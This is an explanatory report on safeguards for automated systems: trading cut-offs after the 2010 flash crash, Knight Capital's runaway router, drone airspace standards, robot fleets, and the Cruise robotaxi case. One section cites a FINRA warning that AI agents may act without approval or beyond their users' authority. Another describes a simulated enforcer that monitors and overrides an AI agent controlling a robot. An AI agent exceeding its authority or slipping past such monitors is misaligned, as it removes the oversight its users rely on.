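On 6 May 2010, US markets had neither common price bands nor the Consolidated Audit Trail. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor's program began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the final report by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs soon started trading the contracts back and forth. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

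On May 6, 2010, stock and futures prices fell more than 5% within minutes. At 2:45:28, software at the futures exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the software paused trading because it detected that the next batch of automatic sales would push the price out of the range in which CME refuses to cancel trades.

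Individual stocks had no such protection. About 86% stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but others fell much further, and some traded at one cent. The one-cent trades involved stub quotes, which firms posted at absurd prices because they had to keep quoting but did not want to trade. The SEC banned these quotes later that year.

No rule had fixed a cut-off for cancelling trades on such a day, so the exchanges had to choose one. According to the SEC, officials from all the stock markets worked out a common standard as trading closed. They cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts the total at more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. About 70% of the securities affected were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and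 trade like a stock.

Consider a stock that cost $40 at 2:40 and recovered to $39 by the close.

| Sale price | Fall from $40 | What happened to the trade | Seller's loss per share, compared with the closing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 62.5% | Cancelled | $0 |
| $17 | 57.5% | Stood | $22 |
| $35 | 12.5% | Stood | $4 |

The investor who sold at $17 would have been better off selling at $15, because that trade would have been cancelled. Any cut-off produces cases like this, but the people who chose this one could already see which trades it would cancel. Setting it high limited the number of cancellations and left most of the losses with the sellers.

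Many of these sellers were individuals with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said that more than $2 billion of such orders had probably been triggered in half an hour. If they had sold at 10% below the closing price, a figure Schapiro assumed for illustration, the investors would have lost over $200 million.

Some buyers lost money because of the cancellations. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $35 would have had to find replacement shares at about $39 once the exchange cancelled the purchase. FOW reports that firms considered this risk during the crash when deciding whether to keep trading, so the possibility of cancellation gave them a reason to stop buying when buyers were needed.

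Within two weeks, according to the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA proposed a five-minute trading pause for individual stocks with severe price swings. In September 2010 the SEC also approved clearer cut-offs for cancelling trades. The cut-off was 3%, 5% or 10% for a single stock, depending on its price, and 30% for events affecting more than 20 stocks.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how Knight's software mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares.

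Knight's order router received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg could no longer detect when to stop. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

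In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading service that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked. On that server, the flag still started Power Peg.

From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders without stopping.

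The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million position limit, which should have revealed the problem almost immediately, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. It also had no automatic limit for the firm as a whole. Its main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades, did not show the limits or raise alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

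The mistaken positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they grew steadily over 45 minutes, they increased by nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in the first second. Knight had a check on order prices, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the ones that led to the mistaken positions.

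Knight's staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the rollback caused it to run there too. The old software had been harmless only while no orders carried that flag. Before a rollback, someone has to check that the restored program can handle the inputs it will now receive.

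Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the orders, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. By the time they stopped, 212 customer orders had led to about 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

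The rule had been in force for a year. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it. The review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A better review would have tested the router with many duplicate orders, outside the live market, to see what stopped them.

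### Why most of Knight's trades stood

Knight's trades affected 154 stocks, so the 30% cut-off from 2010 applied. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved at least 30% from the opening price. In most of the others, Knight had traded far too much, but at prices too close to normal for the trades to be cancelled.

Those trades were a mistake for Knight, but the firms on the other side had accepted orders that looked ordinary and carried on trading. Suppose a dealer sold Knight 1,000 shares at $44 when they were normally worth $40. To avoid the risk of a price change, the dealer immediately made a second trade, called a hedge, buying 1,000 shares from a pension fund at $43.90 for a profit of $100.

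If the exchange cancels only the sale to Knight, the dealer is left with 1,000 shares that cost $43.90 each. Once the price returns to $40, the dealer has lost $3,900 because of Knight's mistake. The exchange could also cancel the pension fund's sale, but the fund may already have spent the money on other shares. Each cancellation can require another, like the domino effect among agents that return to earlier checkpoints. If the dealer had hedged with futures instead, the stock exchange could not cancel the futures trade.

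Cancellation therefore makes most sense when the price was so strange that the other side must have known something was wrong. Someone who buys a $40 share for one cent can hardly have relied on keeping it. The deadlines are short for the same reason. A firm normally has 30 minutes after a trade to ask for a review, so one that does not notice its error for an hour will usually have to bear the loss.

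Price bands have since replaced much of this judgement. In 2022 the exchanges made their cancellation rules permanent and, with some exceptions, stopped reviewing trades made within the bands during normal hours. The bands prevent the most extreme prices, so officials have fewer trades to rule on and dealers can hedge with more confidence.

But the exchanges still need people to step in when the bands are wrong. On 3 June 2024, a software problem in the system that publishes the bands led to trading pauses in dozens of stocks. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which normally cost more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades at these very low prices.

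Some customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had tried to buy during the pause, apparently hoping for a bargain. When trading resumed, their orders went through at prices of up to about $742,000. The exchange cancelled other trades that resulted from the same technical fault, but it refused to cancel these purchases. Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers and lost about $48 million.

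### Do halts and bands work?

The five-second pause in the futures market in 2010 is the most cited success, because prices rose straight after it. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although buyers might have returned anyway. The effect of slowing trade in the stock market that day is less clear. The New York Stock Exchange used its own mechanism to slow trading in falling stocks, but other exchanges kept trading. The CFTC and SEC reported that some thought the slowdown sent orders to venues with fewer buyers and made the fall worse, while others thought it gave buyers time to arrive. A pause on every exchange at once stops orders from moving in this way.

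Common pauses caused problems on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and the bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Traders could not easily value a fund while some of the stocks it held were paused, and several funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The exchanges then changed how trading resumes after a pause, so that a stock was less likely to reopen and immediately halt again.

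A more basic objection is that limits may draw prices toward them, which economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Suppose trading stops when the market is down 7%. A fund that needs to sell today may be willing to wait while the market is down 3%, but at 6% it has a reason to sell immediately, before it loses the chance. If many funds do the same, their selling pushes the market down to the limit and triggers the halt.

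China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. Its new system stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% almost at once, and trading ended for the day about half an hour after the market had opened. The authorities suspended the system after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, so the halts may not have caused the whole fall, but the gap of only two percentage points between the limits gave anyone still holding shares a strong reason to sell quickly.

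The evidence from individual stocks is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weaker. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Traders have less reason to rush if they expect to trade again in a few minutes. American pauses for individual stocks also end with an auction.

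A 7% fall triggered the American market-wide trading halt four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the group's members were judging a system they ran, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts. On this evidence, short pauses with a clear way to reopen seem worth having, but the case for closing a market for the day is much weaker.

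### Trading programs that use language models

The market access rule applies to orders from any kind of program. A language model that requests 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 is subject to the same size limit that should have applied to Knight's router. The limits are less effective against patterns of individually lawful orders, such as the division of products between firms in the simulated market.

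FINRA's 2026 oversight report discusses AI agents separately from its findings on market access. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, recording their actions and decisions, and deciding where a person must approve an action. These suggestions are not new rules and set no thresholds, so brokers must still decide how to turn them into limits that software can enforce.

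## How robot and drone fleets use shared rules, logs and recovery

A collision between two delivery drones cannot be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price, so companies whose drones share airspace compare their plans before take-off. They do this without a central controller, so they face much the same problem as two firms that share an aisle but have separate enforcers.

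### How rival drone companies share airspace

Each company uses a service supplier, a program that files the company's flight plans and checks them against everyone else's. Some delivery companies run their own supplier, and others buy the service. The suppliers follow F3548-21, a technical standard from the international standards body ASTM, titled *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system.

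A supplier describes a flight as a chain of "4D volumes", each a block of airspace with a start and end time. The blocks have to allow for wind, navigation errors and late departures, so a company with more precise drones can book less space. Two flights conflict if a volume from one and a volume from the other share at least one point in space and overlap in time.

A supplier finds possible conflicts by querying a shared discovery service. The service divides the map into grid cells and stores which flights are planned in each cell and how to contact their suppliers (Rios, 2024, *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*). The suppliers then exchange the flight details directly, and the service neither stores nor processes them, according to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*. Several organisations can each host a synchronised copy of the service, partly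 to avoid having to "pick a winner" to run it (Rios, 2024). This also keeps any one company from controlling which suppliers can find each other.

Regulators set the priority levels and decide whether flights at the same level may overlap. A lower-priority flight must be planned around higher-priority ones. Where flights of equal priority may not overlap, the one planned first takes precedence.

### One conflict between two flights

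Suppose companies A and B both want to fly over the same park, with equal priority, and A's supplier files first.

| | A's volume over the park | B's first plan | B's revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 40–60 m | 50–70 m | 50–70 m |
| Time | 14:02–14:05 | 14:04–14:07 | 14:06–14:09 |
| Overlap with A | – | 50–60 m, 14:04–14:05 | None |

B's supplier queries the discovery service, gets the details from A's supplier and finds an overlap of ten metres and one minute. It delays B's whole flight by two minutes and checks every volume again, because the delay could cause a conflict elsewhere. It could instead have raised the flight to 65–85 metres. The standard covers only how suppliers detect conflicts, and each supplier can choose how to resolve them.

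When B's supplier files the new plan, it attaches the current version number of A's plan. If both companies plan at the same moment and B's supplier searches just before A files, its request will lack A's version number. The discovery service then refuses the request and returns A's flight as the one B missed. A published test report from InterUSS, whose software runs the service, includes this case, and the service passed. The token for the warehouse aisle lets only one enforcer act at a time, but this service lets everyone file at once and refuses only plans based on old information.

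However, the service doesn't hold the flight details, so it can check that B's supplier has the latest version of A's plan, but not that B's plan avoids A's flight. A faulty or dishonest supplier could attach the right number and still file a conflicting plan, so the companies have to test each other's software before they let a new supplier join.

The outcome changes if B's flight has a higher priority, for example because it carries a defibrillator. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning note from the drone company DroneUp, describes two priority levels that suppliers in the US programme had to support by 6 March 2026. A high-priority flight is allowed to conflict with a low-priority one, even one already in the air. If A's drone is still on the ground, its supplier must not activate the flight until the conflict is gone. If it is flying, the suppliers alert the operators, and DroneUp's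 design leaves the decision to the pilot. A company must justify the high priority to a committee of the programme before using it.

First come, first served is easy for software to apply, but it rewards companies that book early and book too much. The 2021 standard has no fairness requirements and only makes suppliers log information that could inform future ones. Suppliers also monitor how often an operator's drones leave their booked volumes, which would expose a company that books too little space but not one that books twice what it needs. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management* lists fairness, negotiation and priority among the topics for the next version.

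### When a drone leaves its volume

A supplier also follows each flight after take-off. If the drone leaves its volumes, or its position reports stop for too long, the supplier marks the flight as "nonconforming", adds new volumes that cover where the drone might go, and alerts suppliers with flights nearby. The new volumes may overlap other flights because they reflect what the drone is likely to do, with or without permission, but any new plans for other flights must avoid them.

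If the drone gets back inside its planned volumes, the flight returns to normal. If it stays outside past a time limit, or the operator loses control of it, the flight becomes "contingent", after which it can only end.

The suppliers can refuse a plan, but they can't stop the wind from pushing a drone out of its planned volume. The operator of a nearby flight then has to decide how to respond. The standard doesn't cover last-second avoidance, drones that don't take part, or crewed aircraft for which no one has reserved a block of airspace. ASTM estimates that comparing plans makes midair collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The benefit depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often flights go wrong.

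### Flights in Dallas and the law in late 2026

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tested the standard between July 2022 and April 2023, according to its *UFT Final Report*. The industry's programme began live flights around Dallas on 25 June 2024. Butterworth-Hayes reports in *One year on* that 13 companies and organisations were taking part a year later and that there had been no major safety incidents. The members govern the programme themselves under FAA oversight, and updating their governance rules takes 90 days.

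Failures at one supplier sometimes stopped other companies from getting new flights authorised. Under this design, a supplier that can't get the details of a nearby flight can't show that its own plan is free of conflicts. Butterworth-Hayes reports that such failures were very rare and occurred while suppliers were still qualifying. These failures are safe for drones on the ground, but a competitor's outage can halt a company's deliveries.

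The largest published results come from Flytrex, which shares airspace near Dallas with Wing, another drone delivery company. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, gives Flytrex's figures for January and February 2026. The two companies flew about 8,000 operations in overlapping areas without an airspace conflict, and both were flying at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. At one site, Wing's base was 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The wider programme had 17 participants by then.

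This is good evidence that rival companies can run the system every day, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If each flight had one chance in 2,700 of a conflict that the system missed, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 8,000 flights. Flytrex also gave no figures for how many plans would have overlapped without the system or how often drones left their volumes, so the suppliers' contribution to safety is hard to measure.

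US operators still needed a waiver or exemption to fly drones beyond their own line of sight when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Transforming Aviation* in February 2026. A rule called Part 108 would make such flights routine. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version was still under government review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

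The most disputed part of the proposed rule would sometimes require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The best argument for the provision is that a drone may have no way to detect these aircraft, but a pilot may find a small drone just as hard to see. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January.

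The EU has had common rules since January 2023. Each member state decides where to create "U-space" airspace, and a drone inside it needs a flight authorisation from a certified supplier. Requests of equal priority are first come, first served, as in the US programme. Crewed aircraft in U-space that are not under air traffic control must make themselves electronically visible, whereas the US proposal would require pilots of aircraft that aren't visible in this way to yield. ASTM notes that EU guidance names F3548 as a possible way to comply. Certification is slower and stricter than in the US, and Amit Ganjoo, who heads the supplier ANRA Technologies, told Butterworth-Hayes that Europe will probably have fewer suppliers as a result.

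### Robots on the ground

Ground robots can usually wait for each other, so there is time to negotiate over who goes first. Open-RMF, free software that grew out of work on hospital robots in Singapore, handles this negotiation for fleets from different makers. A program called a fleet adapter connects each fleet to a shared schedule and posts the routes its robots expect to take. When the schedule detects a future conflict, it opens a negotiation.

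Suppose A's robot and B's robot are due in the warehouse aisle at the same time. Each adapter proposes its preferred route, and the other adapter responds with a route that fits around it. B's robot would wait 30 seconds if A's went first, while A's would wait only 12 seconds if B's did. A separate program, the judge, compares the two combinations. If it is designed to minimise total delay, it lets B's robot go first, even if A posted its route earlier.

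Whoever installs the system chooses the judge, and can set it to always favour a robot responding to an emergency. But the judge can choose only among the routes it receives, so an adapter that never submits a route in which its robots wait might get priority because there is no alternative.

Some robot makers don't let outside software change their robots' routes. Open-RMF can still include a fleet that only reports its positions, because the other fleets can plan around it. But a shared space can have at most one such fleet, because two would have no way to avoid each other.

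VDA 5050, an interface from the German car and machinery industries, lets one control program give orders to vehicles from several makers. An order lists the points a vehicle should pass through and the connections between them. The control program releases only the first part of the order, and the vehicle must stop at the end of it unless the program releases more. The program can therefore keep a vehicle out of an aisle by not releasing that stretch. The vehicle reports its position, battery level, load and errors in a common format.

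VDA 5050 does not specify how the control program should choose routes, settle conflicts or resolve a deadlock, and it defines no messages between control programs. If A and B use the same program, the interface lets that program command both fleets. If each keeps its own program, they need something like Open-RMF to share the aisle. In either case, each vehicle relies on its own sensors and brakes to avoid hitting people.

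### A simulated test of runtime governance

Traffic rules control where a robot goes, but a robot with an arm can do harm without going anywhere. The April 2026 study *Harnessing Embodied Agents* puts an enforcer between an AI agent that plans a robot's actions and the robot that carries them out. The enforcer has six parts:

- An admission check refuses actions that the agent has no permission to take.
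- A policy check can allow, refuse or change a command, for example by lowering the speed near people.
- A monitor looks for violations while the robot is moving.
- A recovery manager decides whether to retry, return to a safe state or hand over to a person.
- An override lets people approve or stop actions.
- A log records each proposal, decision and intervention.

The researchers tested it entirely in simulation, using a single robot arm on a mobile base and 1,000 trials for each method. In half the trials, the agent requested an action it was not allowed to take. In the others, a permitted action went wrong partway through, for instance because the arm used too much force or a person came too close. The table compares the full design, a filter that only checks actions before they start, and a setup with no enforcer.

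| | No enforcer | Filter only | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations that continued unsafely | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries | 33.4% | 32.0% | 90.7% |
| Successful rollbacks | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |

The filter alone blocked as many unauthorised actions as the full design. The monitor and recovery manager helped once an action had started, which supports including both. Removing only the recovery manager reduced successful recoveries to about 31%.

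The detection rate means little because the researchers chose it. The simulated monitor noticed a violation with a preset probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the setting, and these average 60%. Real sensors might do much better or much worse. The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. All violations continued when the researchers removed the monitor, but only 79.6% did when they kept it and set its detection probability to zero.

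The monitor did worst at detecting when a person came too close. It caught only 24.8% of these cases because it used this signal only in the setting meant for spaces shared with people. That may be reasonable for a fenced-off robot, but if someone chooses the wrong setting, the monitor won't protect a person who walks in.

### Safe states and the danger of stopping

Rollbacks succeeded only about half the time, partly because some actions, such as inspecting a room, leave nothing to reverse. The robot reverses other actions in the study by taking a new action. For example, the listed rollback for grasping an object is to release it and pull the arm back. This is closer to a compensating step in a saga than to restoring a database, and the new action can cause damage. If the robot has already lifted a glass jar off the table, releasing it could break the jar.

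Physical rollback therefore usually means reaching a safe state, where the robot can stay without causing further harm. A robot holding a jar might put it on the nearest flat surface, even if the jar came from somewhere else, and then fold its arm.

Stopping isn't always safe when a machine has a fault. A drone that cuts its motors falls, and one that hovers will eventually run out of battery. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps pressing. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes an enforcer that halts all actions if it crashes, and acknowledges that this could itself cause failures when time is short. A safer design would store a suitable fallback on the robot for each kind of action, so that it could, for example, finish putting down a jar even if it lost contact with the enforcer.

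Driverless cars have the same problem. Their usual safe state is stationary, preferably out of the way of traffic. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but this car should have stayed where it was.

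### Recalling a fleet's software

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and replaced it with a version that kept a car stationary after this kind of crash. Cruise estimated that with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for ordinary road testing to reveal reliably.

A software recall changes how a fleet will behave but leaves physical recovery to deal with what a vehicle has already done. The update could not help the injured woman, who needed medical care and compensation. It also moved the fleet to a new version instead of rolling back to an old one. Rolling back can make matters worse, as it did for Knight Capital.

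Identical software makes a fleet quick to repair, but any fault in it affects every vehicle. An operator can limit the damage by updating a few vehicles first, and should wait until each vehicle has parked before changing its driving rules.

### What vehicle recorders must store

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane, requires a recorder for automated driving. It must make an entry whenever:

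- the automated system switches on or off
- the system asks the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the car begins a manoeuvre to reach a safe stop
- the car detects a collision
- the system or the car has a severe failure

Each entry includes the date and time, the reason if one applies, and the software version. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, which is meant to cover about six months of use. The clock may be wrong by up to a second, so two cars' records may not show which one braked first. Cars also have an older type of crash recorder that stores measurements such as speed and braking. A US rule adopted in December 2024 extends the period it records before a crash from 5 seconds to 20.

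These entries would show that a car detected a collision and then tried to reach a safe stop, but not that its software had mistaken a person under the car for a side impact. To find that kind of error, investigators also need the sensor data and the software's interpretation of it, and the manufacturer may be the only party that has them.

According to Lamprecht's note, suppliers in the US drone programme may keep data they received from other suppliers for no more than 1,080 hours (45 days), unless the authorities need it for longer to analyse an incident. Someone who starts investigating a near miss two months later may have to ask each supplier for its own records and compare them.

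The Cruise case shows why an investigator should be able to get the records directly. Cruise had video of its car dragging the pedestrian, but its first written reports to the US road safety regulator omitted the dragging. The company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 over the incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.
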